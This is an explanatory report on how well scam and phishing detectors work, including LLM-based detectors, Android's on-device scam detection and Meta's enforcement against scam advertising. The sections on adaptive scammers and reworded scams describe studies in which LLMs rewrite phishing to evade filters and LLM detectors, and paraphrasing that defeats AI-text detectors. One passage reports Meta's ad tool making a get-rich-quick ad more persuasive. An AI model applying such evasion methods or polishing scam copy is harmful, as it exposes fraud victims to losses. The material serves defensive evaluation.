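The share of correct flags falls when scams become rarer, but the detection rate should not fall unless the scams also become harder for the detector to recognise. *Distinguishing Scams and Fraud with Ensemble Learning* (Chadalavada, Huang and Staddon, 2024) gives an example of both declines. The researchers sorted complaints to a US consumer agency into scams, where the victim is tricked into paying, and other fraud, such as theft from an account. Their system counted a complaint as a scam only if Gemini and GPT-4 agreed on it across three prompts. On the 300 complaints used to develop the prompts, it found 84 percent of the scams, and 95 percent of its flags were correct.

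The researchers then tried the system on complaints that consumers had not filed under "fraud or scam". It found 33 percent of the scams, and 25 percent of its flags were right. Scams are presumably rarer among such complaints, which would explain some of the fall in the share of correct flags. Consumers who do not call something a scam probably describe it less clearly, which would make the scams harder to find. The researchers point out that they had designed the system for the narrower task.

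A detector trained on a small collection can also do worse on samples from other sources. Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 1,200 of their samples. It correctly labeled 59 percent of held-back samples from the same sources, nearly matching the largest LLMs. On 59,991 samples from a security company, its accuracy fell to 39 percent, while Llama 3.1 70B, which had no special training, went only from 61 to 60 percent. Part of BERT's drop may come from a different mix of labels, since its first test set had equal numbers of scam, clean and uncertain samples and the company's data did not. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the 99 percent that fine-tuned models reached in the counter-scam study.

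Many tests also inflate scores by using finished conversations. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) describes a detector that scores phone calls in progress and can make useful predictions before they end. Its training labels mark only whether a whole call was a scam, so the test cannot measure how long after the first fraudulent sentence a warning would come. In a call about an urgent bank transfer, a one-minute delay may be too long. The English calls were scripted dialogues in synthetic voices, without the interruptions, accents and background noise of real calls.

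Rewording scam messages to evade detection lowers scores further. In *Scam Shield*, Chang, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on reworded messages, and it reached 87 percent accuracy on them, compared with 78 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Detection on an encrypted phone

A detector that reads whole conversations needs access to them. Gressel and colleagues report that scam operators move promising targets to encrypted apps partly to avoid detection by social media platforms. On those apps, messages can be checked only on the phone.

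Google has offered automated scam detection on some Android phones for calls and text messages. During calls, its Scam Detection feature listens for speech patterns common in fraud and warns the user with a notification, a sound and a vibration. According to Google's *Use Scam Detection*, newer Pixel phones run the check with Gemini Nano, a small on-device model, and the phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it to Google. Users must turn the feature on for calls, and the phone beeps at the start and every few minutes to let the other person know it is running. Google extended the feature to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in February 2026, according to Android Authority's *Google's Scam Detection is now on the Galaxy S26* (2026).

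According to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*, a Gemini model on some recent phones in the United States, Canada and Britain can better detect the gradual manipulation in job scams and romance baiting by text message. The feature targets messages from unknown senders, and call detection never runs in calls with the user's contacts. These restrictions limit false alarms, but they make detection better suited to a wrong-number text than to a scam that lasts for months. Once a target saves the scammer's number as a contact, the phone will not check a call in which the scammer explains how to invest.

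Google has not published a detection rate or a false positive rate for these features. It reports more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but that number includes everything its systems blocked or flagged, even ordinary spam, and does not show how many flags were right. Farafonova, Pastor Nieto and Pareek (2025), in *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe*, cite a survey of about 5,000 smartphone users that Google ran with the polling company YouGov. Android users were 58 percent more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. The difference may come from spam filters, from who buys which phone or from what people remember, and a count of scam texts does not measure scams that begin with a friendly chat. The post also cites two phone comparisons, which mainly counted security features.

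Phones also have far less computing power than the servers in the laboratory tests. Adnan and colleagues ran their detector on a model with 671 billion parameters, which is far too large for a phone. With a 72-billion-parameter model, the detector still found nearly all the romance-fraud chats, but it needed about 15 messages on average instead of 9. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) found that the small models that can run on phones were often less accurate than larger ones on long, complex phone scams. The paper proposes removing personal details on the phone and sending the rest to a larger model on a server. Users would have to accept that part of a private conversation leaves the device.

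Scam detectors can also read encrypted chats through notifications. When a message arrives, the phone decrypts it and often displays the text in a notification, which the operating system can check without the app's involvement. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* lists chat notifications among the places where Android detects scams, and Android 17 adds this check to its optional Advanced Protection mode, according to Help Net Security's *Android pushes new scam, theft, and AI protections in 2026 update wave*. Notifications normally contain only the other person's messages and may truncate long ones, so the detector gets about half of the conversation.

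Even a correct warning helps only if the user acts on it. Adnan and colleagues had 45 people read conversations alongside their detector's advice. After a scam warning, people chose a safe action 87 percent of the time. In the 33 responses that disagreed with the warning, people still chose a safe action 67 percent of the time and would have continued the conversation 21 percent of the time. The participants were reading strangers' chats, so the study did not test how people respond to warnings about somebody they have come to trust.

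A phone's warnings would be more useful if the service could combine them across an account's conversations. Suppose a phone told the service only that a warning had appeared. With the error rates from the earlier example, a scammer with 50 conversations would collect about 48 warnings, and an ordinary user with as many would usually collect none or one. The service could then ban the scammer with little risk of a mistake. But it would also learn something about what people say in private chats, which encryption is supposed to prevent.

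## Tests of detectors against scammers who adapt

Most of the scams in the laboratory tests came from people who had never tried to get past the detector. On a platform, scammers soon learn which of their messages get through and change the rest.

A classifier trained on past scams learns the features that separated them from legitimate messages in its training data. Some of these features are essential to the fraud, such as a request to send money to a stranger. Many are incidental, such as stock phrases, an urgent tone or spelling mistakes. Incidental features are easy to learn because they recur in thousands of copies of the same script. Scammers can use an LLM to remove them with little effort while keeping the request intact.

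Scammers can find wording that gets past a filter without knowing how the classifier works. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of new wordings, and a scam operation tries 20 of them from separate accounts. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If the operation then uses that wording everywhere, the filter will miss nearly all of its messages, although it would still catch 90 percent of new wordings in a test. A platform can ban accounts in batches some days later, which makes it harder for scammers to tell which wordings were caught, but they keep working in the meantime.

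Machine-learning researchers call this problem concept drift. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, describe it as a change in P(x, y), the joint probability of a message's features x and its label y. One part of this, P(x), changes when messages start to look different, for example when polite scams replace urgent ones. The other part, P(y|x), changes when the same features become more or less likely to indicate a scam. For example, fluent English in a message claiming to be from a bank was once mild evidence that it was genuine, but is now hardly evidence at all. A change in P(y|x) is harder to repair because there may be too few newly labelled messages to retrain the model.

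### Detecting AI writing is a different task

Many scammers use LLMs, but even a perfect detector of AI-written text would miss some scams and flag some honest users. A trafficked worker may type a scam by hand, and an honest seller may have an LLM translate every reply.

AI-text detectors can also become less reliable when models change or someone edits the text, according to *Your Token Is Gone* (2026), a proposal for running up the LLM bills of scam operations. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025) had an LLM paraphrase AI-generated text, which reduced detection rates by an average of about 88 percent across a range of detectors.

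Detectors also face a theoretical limit on their AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Sadasivan and colleagues proved in 2023 that the limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that an AI text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap.

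At any threshold, the texts that a detector flags form a set. The detection rate is the probability that an AI text falls into this set, and the false positive rate is the probability that a human text does. The two rates can therefore differ by at most TV, so the detection rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and never more than 1. Averaging this maximum over all false positive rates from 0 to 1 gives the limit:

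AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, the AUROC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, the best possible detector would catch no more than 21 percent of AI texts. The limit is severe only when LLMs write very much like people. At a TV of 0.9, it hardly matters, because it allows an AUROC of 0.995.

Scam intent does not have to become harder to detect as LLMs write more like people. The arithmetic is the same as for AI-text detection, but TV is then the distance between scams and honest messages, which does not have to shrink. However natural the writing, a scammer must eventually ask for money, a login or a deposit on a fake trading site. While the scammer is still building trust, though, the distance may be very small. Lin's question about Martin's daughter could have come from a real friend, so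 a detector that saw only that message could not do much better than guess.

### Filters tested on reworded scams

Much of the evidence on rewording comes from phishing emails, because researchers have large public collections of them. In *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024), Afane, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o reword 600 phishing emails to get past filters, then sent the original and reworded versions to Gmail test accounts. Their results table seems to have two column labels swapped. With the labels corrected, Gmail's filter caught 589 of the original emails, 559 after one kind of rewording and 483 after another. It also flagged 27 of 600 legitimate emails, or 4.5 percent. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, caught 576 of the originals and 465 after the second kind of rewording. The original emails came from an old public collection that the filters' developers may have used, so the figures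 before rewording may be too high.

LLMs used as detectors have the same weakness. In *Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities* (Chang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 recognised 82 percent of ordinary scam messages but only 67 percent of scams that GPT-4 had altered. The rate fell by 13 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 15 for Llama 3.1 8B. Because the test included only 126 altered messages, GPT-3.5's true rate on them could be from about 59 to 75 percent. In *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025), an LLM reworded spam that GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, had caught. GPT-4o then missed 25 to 52 percent of it.

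These detectors are now old, but a 2026 test also found a drop in detection. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors*, Liu and Stirewalt used DistilBERT, a small language model, with about 82,000 emails. It detected 99.7 percent of the original phishing emails and 88.0 percent of those an LLM had rewritten, so misses rose from 3 to 120 per 1,000 phishing emails. The researchers did not report how many legitimate emails the model flagged.

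Some of the largest drops in detector accuracy come from changes that would also ruin the scam. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six deep-learning filters on emails from the energy company Enron, and all six reached 97 to 99 percent accuracy. When the researchers replaced the most telling words with a symbol outside the filters' vocabulary, the accuracy of two filters fell to 55 percent, close to chance. But recipients might not be able to read such an email either. When they used synonyms instead, accuracy stayed between 94 and 97 percent, though many of the chosen words had no synonym.

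The same six filters did badly on 1,000 emails that GPT-3.5 wrote, half of them spam. Five of the filters classified only 32 to 46 percent of the emails correctly, worse than chance, while DistilBERT classified 71 percent correctly. But GPT-3.5 wrote the ordinary emails too, and the Enron emails are more than twenty years old. The filters may have failed because all the emails were unfamiliar rather than because AI-written spam is especially hard to detect.

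Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared ten published detectors on human-written and LLM-written phishing. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both false alarms and missed phishing and is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Nine detectors did worse on the LLM-written phishing, and the best detector on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53. The LLM-written emails were not reworded versions of the human-written ones, so other differences between the two sets may explain part of the drop.

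The score also depended on which LLM wrote the phishing emails. With the same method of generating emails, that detector scored 0.64 on those written by a Llama model but 0.19 on those written by a Claude model. A platform that tests its filter against one LLM may therefore learn little about how well the filter detects phishing written by another.

Chen and colleagues also found one reason for the difficulty. Among emails written by people, phishing emails used more persuasion than legitimate ones, for example by trying to seem likeable or authoritative. LLMs increased persuasion in both, and for most types of persuasion the increase was larger in legitimate emails. As more honest people write with LLMs, persuasive language becomes a weaker sign of fraud even if scammers change nothing.

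### When ordinary mail changes too

Changes in phishing and changes in ordinary mail can each make a detector worse, so it is useful to test them separately. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) did this in *CyberCane* with DataPhish 2025, a collection of emails written by people and LLMs. They first trained detectors on human-written phishing and tested them on LLM-written phishing, using ordinary mail from the same source for both training and testing. Three trained classifiers caught 92 to 93 percent of the LLM-written phishing, about the same share as for human-written phishing, with false positive rates between 0.5 and 1.2 percent.

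A simpler detector, which compared the words in each email with those in known phishing, did much worse. It caught 44 percent of new phishing emails written by humans and 27 percent of those written by LLMs. A version that compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) caught 88 percent of both.

The results of the rewording tests are easier to compare as detection rates:

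| Detector and test | Human-written or original scams caught | LLM-written or altered scams caught |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail filter, harder rewording (Afane and colleagues) | 98.2% | 80.5% |
| SpamAssassin, harder rewording (Afane and colleagues) | 96.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-3.5 (*Exposing LLM Vulnerabilities*) | 82% | 67% |
| DistilBERT (Liu and Stirewalt) | 99.7% | 88.0% |
| Classifier trained on embeddings (Hakim and colleagues) | 91.6% | 92.6% |
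| Word comparison with known phishing (Hakim and colleagues) | 44.0% | 27.2% |

The tests probably disagree partly because the rewording served different purposes. Afane and colleagues asked for emails that would pass a filter, while the rewrites in DataPhish seem to have changed the wording but kept the content. Rewording a scam specifically to pass a filter therefore often gets it past a good classifier, but changing only its style does not always work.

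Legitimate email caused a much larger problem in Hakim and colleagues' other test. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1 percent of the legitimate emails in an older public collection, then applied it to DataPhish, where the trained classifiers flagged 20 to 23 percent. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. The classifiers still generally ranked phishing above legitimate email, but legitimate emails scored higher in DataPhish than in the older collection, so the old threshold was too low.

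Hakim and colleagues therefore built a detector that scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing and uses legitimate mail only to set the threshold. Under the same conditions, it flagged 5.4 percent of legitimate emails and caught 86.4 percent of the phishing, while the comparable trained classifier flagged 20.2 percent and caught 99.7 percent. The new detector's threshold carried over to other mail better when it was set on a broad collection (1.4 percent false positives) than on a single academic mailing list (26.9 percent).

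An organisation that has its own labelled legitimate mail can avoid most of this problem by using that mail to set the threshold. An email provider may be able to do this, but an encrypted messaging service cannot read its users' ordinary chats.

### Training on altered scams

One defence is adversarial training, in which developers add altered scams to the training data with the correct label. Afane and colleagues did this with phishing emails that LLMs had reworded. The accuracy of three simple classifiers on these emails rose by 10 to 13 percent, and the best reached 94.4 percent. However, the test set contained only phishing, so a classifier that flagged every email would have scored 100 percent. The test does not show how many more legitimate emails the retrained classifiers would flag.

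The *Scam Shield* experiment included legitimate messages. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 messages, a third of them altered scams. On a test set with altered scams, training raised the model's detection rate from 73 to 82 percent and the share of its flags that were correct from 51 to 89 percent, so it missed fewer scams and raised fewer false alarms.

The test favoured the model, though, because the researchers had used nearly the same instructions to alter the scams in the training and test sets. The result shows that a detector can learn to resist rewording that its developers have already seen, but scammers can ask an LLM for a different style when one stops working.

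The final system, which added a vote among simpler classifiers, still caught only 73 percent of romance scams, compared with 97 percent of finance scams. Chang and colleagues attribute the gap to the emotional content of romance scams, which may not clearly mention money. Adversarial training cannot make up for evidence missing from the message.

### Layers and updates

*Scam Shield* tests a layered detector in which four simple classifiers judge each message and a trained Llama model decides only when they disagree. Compared with the Llama model alone, this raised the detection rate from 82 to 85 percent and the share of flags that were correct from 89 to 95 percent. It also cut the processing time for 1,200 messages from 2,296 to 995 seconds. If about half of the test messages were scams, the false positive rate fell from roughly 10 to 4.5 percent, which would still be far too high for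 a platform where scams are rare.

Layers can also protect against scammers who hide a scam among harmless text. When Hakim and colleagues added an equal amount of legitimate text to each phishing email, the share their detector caught fell from 86 to 52 percent. A second version, which also scored each part of the email separately, caught 72 percent. Without the added text, the second version caught slightly fewer phishing emails than the first (82 percent compared with 86) but had a lower false positive rate (2.7 percent compared with 5.4).

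Developers can also update detectors more often. Retraining needs recent, reliably labelled examples, which arrive slowly in romance baiting because a victim may take months to realise that the chat was a scam. By then the operation may have changed its script. Fernando and Komninos propose measuring how far each new message is from the examples of its assigned class, and retraining when too many are unusually far away. This could show, before many victims complain, that a classifier is becoming outdated, but somebody would still have to label the new messages.

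Updating a list of examples can be quicker than updating the model. In *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, the LLM draws on a database of known scams, so developers can add a new scam without retraining. Hakim and colleagues' detector could be updated similarly, by adding new phishing emails to the collection it searches. With either method, someone still has to recognise the first examples of a new scam.

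Platforms can also adjust the threshold without new labels. Hakim and colleagues used the scores of unlabelled DataPhish emails to estimate which were legitimate, and reset the threshold accordingly. Calibrated on the same older collection as before, the best trained classifier caught 91.7 percent of the phishing with a false positive rate of 5.0 percent. Their own detector's false positive rate fell to 0.3 percent, but it caught only 62 percent of the phishing. With other collections of ordinary mail, the adjustment brought the trained classifiers' false positive rates close to the intended 1 percent in some cases and left them above 3 percent in others.

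### Signals that are costly to fake

Scammers can easily change their wording, so a more durable defence would use signals that take money or time to replace. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* reports that 76 percent of the phishing links that began an infection in 2025 appeared only once across the customers' systems, so a list of known bad links would not have caught them. But 94 percent of those one-off links reused infrastructure that had already appeared in earlier cases.

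Many legitimate sites may share the same infrastructure, so the 94 percent is not a detection rate. Blocking a popular hosting service to stop a scam page would also block the service's honest customers. The figures do not include how many legitimate links such a rule would flag.

Scammers who adapt their messages still leave traces in their accounts. An LLM can write a new introduction in seconds, but it cannot give an account three years of ordinary friendships. Scammers can buy old accounts or leave new ones idle, which takes money or time. A platform can also notice that 40 supposedly unrelated accounts use the same few phones, and scammers would have to buy more phones to avoid this. Strict rules produce false positives, since rules about account history penalise new users, and rules about devices penalise families, refugees in shared housing and shops that lend phones to customers.

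Payment destinations are harder to disguise because the money must eventually reach someone who can spend it. A scammer can create a new cryptocurrency address for free but usually needs an exchange account to turn the funds into cash. If several victims' payments lead to the same account, a bank or exchange can link them even when the chats have nothing in common. But this link appears only after several people have paid, so it may not protect the first victims. A rule that counted only the number of senders would also flag brokers and exchanges, which receive payments from many unrelated people.

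Public tests provide little evidence of how far signals from accounts, devices or payments would restore detection, because the datasets usually contain only the messages. Hakim and colleagues had to switch off some of their sender-domain checks because the old emails lacked the necessary technical data.

Suppose, for example, that rewording cuts a text filter's detection rate from 95 to 80 percent, with a false positive rate of 1 percent. The platform adds a check for shared devices that catches 60 percent of scam accounts and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of legitimate ones. If the two checks make independent mistakes and the platform acts when either flags an account, it catches 92 percent of scam accounts and wrongly flags about 1.5 percent of legitimate ones. If it acts only when both flag an account, it catches 48 percent but wrongly flags only 0.005 percent, or 1 legitimate account in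 20,000. A platform could use the first rule for warnings and the second for automatic bans.

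## Platforms' internal records of enforcement

A platform that combines several checks must still decide how certain to be before banning anyone and how much revenue to give up. Companies rarely publish these decisions. The best evidence of them comes from internal Meta documents that Reuters reporters Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham described in a series of articles in November and December 2025. The Pulitzer Prizes, which honoured the reporters, republish the articles in full.

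Because Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety teams wrote the documents for colleagues over about four years, the documents are good evidence of which rules applied and what managers knew. They are weaker evidence of how much fraud there was, because a safety team that wants more staff has a reason to estimate high, and the articles do not explain how staff arrived at most of the figures. Reuters also chose which passages to quote. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". None of the estimates separates advertisements made with AI from the rest.

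### What Meta's staff estimated

In December 2024, Meta staff estimated that the company showed its users 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day, meaning advertisements with clear signs of fraud. The figure appears to count every time an advertisement is shown, which would be an average of about five per user if three billion people use the apps daily. A presentation from the same month estimated that there were also 22 billion unpaid scam attempts a day, including fake dating profiles, fraudulent listings on Facebook Marketplace and false cures in cancer-treatment groups. A romance-baiting scam that starts with a friend request would presumably count as unpaid.

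The estimate that 10 percent of Meta's 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from prohibited advertising covers scams, illegal gambling, banned medical products and other banned goods. Headlines often attributed the whole amount to scams. Higher-risk scam advertisements alone brought in about $7 billion a year, or roughly 4 percent of revenue. Stone called the 10.1 percent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate advertisements. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower number but declined to give it. Even if half of the $16 billion came from legitimate advertisers, the other $8 billion would still come from prohibited advertising.

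By an estimate that Meta's safety staff made in May 2025, one in three successful American scams involved Facebook, Instagram or another Meta service. "Involved" is a loose measure, since it would presumably include a scam that began on a dating site and moved to WhatsApp, where Meta could not have read the messages.

### Scams that Meta's rules did not cover

In autumn 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at people there. Meta's staff found that 23 percent broke the company's rules. The rest violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter", according to a Meta presentation. They included offers of 80 percent off a designer brand, promotions for fake concert tickets, and job advertisements from accounts that falsely claimed to be large technology companies. The police chose the examples, so the 23 percent may not hold for scams in general.

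Gaps in the rules also limit the software. A classifier learns from reviewers' labels, and reviewers who follow the rules would label a fake concert ticket as acceptable. A classifier that caught 90 percent of the advertisements that break Meta's rules might therefore catch only about 21 percent of the police's examples, while the company's own tests would still show a 90 percent detection rate.

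In April 2025, Meta staff found $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam advertisements from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister, and noted that current policies would not flag the account. Stone said Meta removed the advertisements for other reasons.

User reports could fill some of these gaps. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that Facebook and Instagram users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 percent of these reports. Meta hoped to reduce that share to 75 percent. Reuters quotes no reply from Meta to the 96 percent estimate. Stone said the company had since greatly expanded its staff working on scam advertising, but the user reports concerned messages.

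The estimate is three years old, but the same problem appeared in a case from October 2024. A scammer took over the Facebook account of a recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force and used it to promote cryptocurrency investments to her friends. She reported the account several times and estimated that she and her friends filed more than 100 reports. Meta took about a month or longer to remove it. By then, one of her former colleagues had lost C$40,000, and the scammer had defrauded at least four other people the recruiter knew from the military. Meta declined to comment.

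### The 95 percent threshold

Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is committing fraud. According to the documents, it banned an advertiser only when that estimate reached 95 percent.

A short calculation gives the trade-off behind such a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a scammer, *B* the cost of banning an honest advertiser, and *H* the harm from leaving a scammer in place. A ban does damage only if the advertiser is honest, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *pH*. Banning is therefore the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

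*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

A 95 percent threshold for banning advertisers is best only if one wrongful ban is as bad as 19 missed scammers. Meta may never have done this calculation, but a company that uses the threshold acts as though this were true. If 1,000 advertisers each had a 90 percent probability of fraud, the rule would leave about 900 scammers on the platform to avoid banning about 100 honest advertisers.

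The best threshold depends heavily on what is at stake, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | Cost of a wrongful ban | Harm from a missed scammer | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop loses sales until it wins an appeal; the scam sells fake investments | $2,000 | $40,000 | 4.8% |
| The ban also cuts off 100 honest clients of an advertising agency | $200,000 | $40,000 | 83% |
| The same shop; the "scam" sells shoddy phone cases | $2,000 | $105 | 95% |
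| The platform only pauses the account for a day while a person checks it | $50 | $40,000 | 0.1% |

A 95 percent threshold can be reasonable if a ban is permanent, appeals are slow, the offence does little harm, or another check will soon catch the scammers who fall below it. It is much harder to defend for an advertiser who is probably selling fake investments, unless the platform counts mainly its own losses. The platform loses an advertiser's business when it bans one wrongly, but victims bear most of the harm when it misses a scam.

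The calculation also assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If only 70 percent of the advertisers that the software scores at 95 percent are scammers, the true threshold is 70 percent, and the implied ratio falls from 19 to about 2.3. The published passages do not include a test of this assumption.

The rarity of scams is a weaker excuse for high detection thresholds in advertising than in private messages, where low thresholds would flag many legitimate conversations. According to a 2022 Meta analysis, 70 percent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or poor-quality products. Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they are created. Even if only 1 in 10 new advertisers were a scammer, the classifier in the earlier example would be right about 91 percent of the advertisers it flagged, compared with 9 percent of the conversations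 it flagged when 1 in 1,000 was a scam.

No threshold would catch every scammer. MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta, in a September 2026 court filing, called it an "impossible task" to keep users from ever seeing misleading content. Meta is right, but this does not justify any particular threshold.

Meta also had strike rules, which depended on how much an advertiser spent. A small advertiser had to be caught promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes. If each strike had an even chance of being a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that all eight were mistakes would be 1 in 256. Real mistakes are not independent, since software that misjudges one advertisement will probably misjudge its copies, but that is a reason for a person to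 review the account early and cannot explain a limit of 500.

### Higher prices for suspected scammers

From 2024, Meta made likely scammers below the 95 percent threshold pay more than other advertisers to win its automated ad auctions. Meta called these higher prices "penalty bids". Stone said they were meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that testing in the following months showed a decline in scam reports and a slight decline in advertising revenue.

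The surcharge makes the 95 percent threshold look less extreme, because suspects below it still face a penalty. Suppose the surcharge halves the harm a scammer does and harms an honest advertiser a tenth as much as a ban would. The threshold then implies that a wrongful ban is about 11 times as harmful as a missed scammer, compared with 19 times without the surcharge.

The harm the surcharge prevents depends on scammers' profits. If it raises the price of 1,000 views from $10 to $15, a seller of counterfeit shoes who makes $12 per 1,000 views will drop out, but an investment scammer who makes $200 will pay the extra $5 and carry on. The surcharge is therefore likely to remove low-value scams first and leave those that take people's savings. Honest advertisers also pay it when the software flags them by mistake, and Meta earns more from each scam advertisement that still runs.

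Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide. Meta found in 2024 that more than half of the company's advertisements broke the rules against deceptive practices, but it charged the company higher prices instead of dropping it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with the company but did not say when.

#### A limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15 percent of its revenue, according to a February document. That is about $135 million out of $90 billion. The limit also covered revenue lost when the team blocked honest advertisers by mistake. Higher-risk scam advertisements brought in roughly $3.5 billion every six months, so even a team that made no mistakes could have removed only about 4 percent of that revenue.

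Stone said that the 0.15 percent came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give his account some support. After a meeting with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives decided to reduce the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1 percent in 2024 to 7.3 percent by the end of 2025, 6 percent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 percent in 2027. The 2.8-point cut planned for 2025 would be worth about $2.5 billion in half a year, so removing $135 million worth of advertising could not achieve it. Either the limit covered only part of the effort, or managers expected most of the reduction to come from other measures. But the manager in charge told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails," so the team had reason to treat the figure as a limit.

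### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

China's government bars its citizens from Meta's social media but lets Chinese companies advertise there to people abroad. These companies brought Meta $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta's staff calculated that about 19 percent of the Chinese revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a special team, and in the second half of 2024 the share fell to 9 percent. According to a document from late that year, the team was asked to "pause" its work because of a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta then disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16 percent.

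The share fell when enforcement increased and rose when enforcement decreased. This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, in which something else may have changed at the same time. Here, another cause would have had to change both times.

Changes in legitimate advertising cannot easily explain the fall and later rise in banned advertising's share of Meta's Chinese revenue. For the share to fall from 19 to 9 percent with no drop in banned advertising, legitimate Chinese advertising would have had to grow about 2.4-fold within months. The later rise could partly reflect a fall in legitimate spending. The retailers Shein and Temu together spent $17 million a day in mid-2024, about a third of Meta's Chinese revenue. But even if both had stopped advertising, the banned share would have risen from 9 to only about 14 percent.

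It is harder to tell which change caused the rebound. Around the time it disbanded the team, Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese advertising agencies and shelved other measures that had worked in internal tests. Reuters links the rebound to the new agencies, but they brought in only $240 million a year, half of it ($120 million) from advertisements that broke the rules. An increase of 7 percentage points on $18.4 billion is about $1.3 billion, roughly ten times that $120 million. Unless the new agencies grew enormously, most of the rebound came through other accounts.

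Many of those accounts had special protection. Meta sells most of its Chinese advertising through 11 large agencies. When its software flagged an advertisement from one of these agencies, the advertisement kept running until a person reviewed it, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025, staff sampled 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of banned advertising in a month, and more than 75 percent of the spending came from protected accounts. When one staff member asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million. Stone said that these numbers were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

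Horwitz tested the protection himself in November 2025. He told three agencies that he wanted to run advertisements that broke Meta's rules, and each set up an account for him for $30 or less. His advertisements, which asked whether people wanted a weekly return of 10 percent, reached more than 20,000 users and drew over three dozen inquiries. When he had tried without an agency, Meta's systems had quickly shut the advertisements down. Using an agency was easy in this test, though a handful of advertisements is too few to show how often it works.

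Meta's AI tool for advertisers also offered Horwitz ten new versions of a get-rich-quick advertisement, with AI-generated people and lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" The tool made the advertisement more persuasive before any filter had stopped it. After Horwitz's inquiries, Meta deleted its directory of recommended agencies and said it was reviewing the programme.

Stone said that the China team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China. He added that the teams doubled their goal for reducing scams (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). Moving staff from one country to a global effort can be sensible. About a quarter of the banned advertising on Meta's platforms came from China, so halving that amount reduced the worldwide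 total by roughly an eighth. To justify the change, the global effort would have had to reduce the total by more than that, and Meta has not published figures that show whether it did.

### What Meta now publishes

Meta began to publish data on scams in 2026. It removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent of them before anyone reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). These figures do not include the scam advertisements that Meta missed. If it had missed 300 million, it would have removed only about a third of the total, and the 92 percent figure would be the same.

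Ignoring user reports can raise the 92 percent figure. Suppose the software finds 92 scam advertisements and Meta removes another 8 because of reports. If Meta acted on twice as many valid reports, it would remove 108 advertisements in total, and the software's share would fall to about 85 percent.

Meta publishes prevalence for some other kinds of content, which it measures by reviewing samples. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, for example, was 0.15 to 0.16 percent. A similar figure for scam advertisements would be far more useful than a count of removals, though it would still depend on whether reviewers counted scams that don't technically break the rules. Meta says its scam data will become more comprehensive.

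As evidence of progress, Meta prefers to cite a 58 percent fall in user reports of scam advertisements in the 18 months to November 2025. The fall could mean that people saw far fewer scams, that they stopped reporting because nothing happened, or that the remaining scams were harder to recognise. The number of reports also depends on how easy reporting is. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not give users simple ways to report illegal content (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

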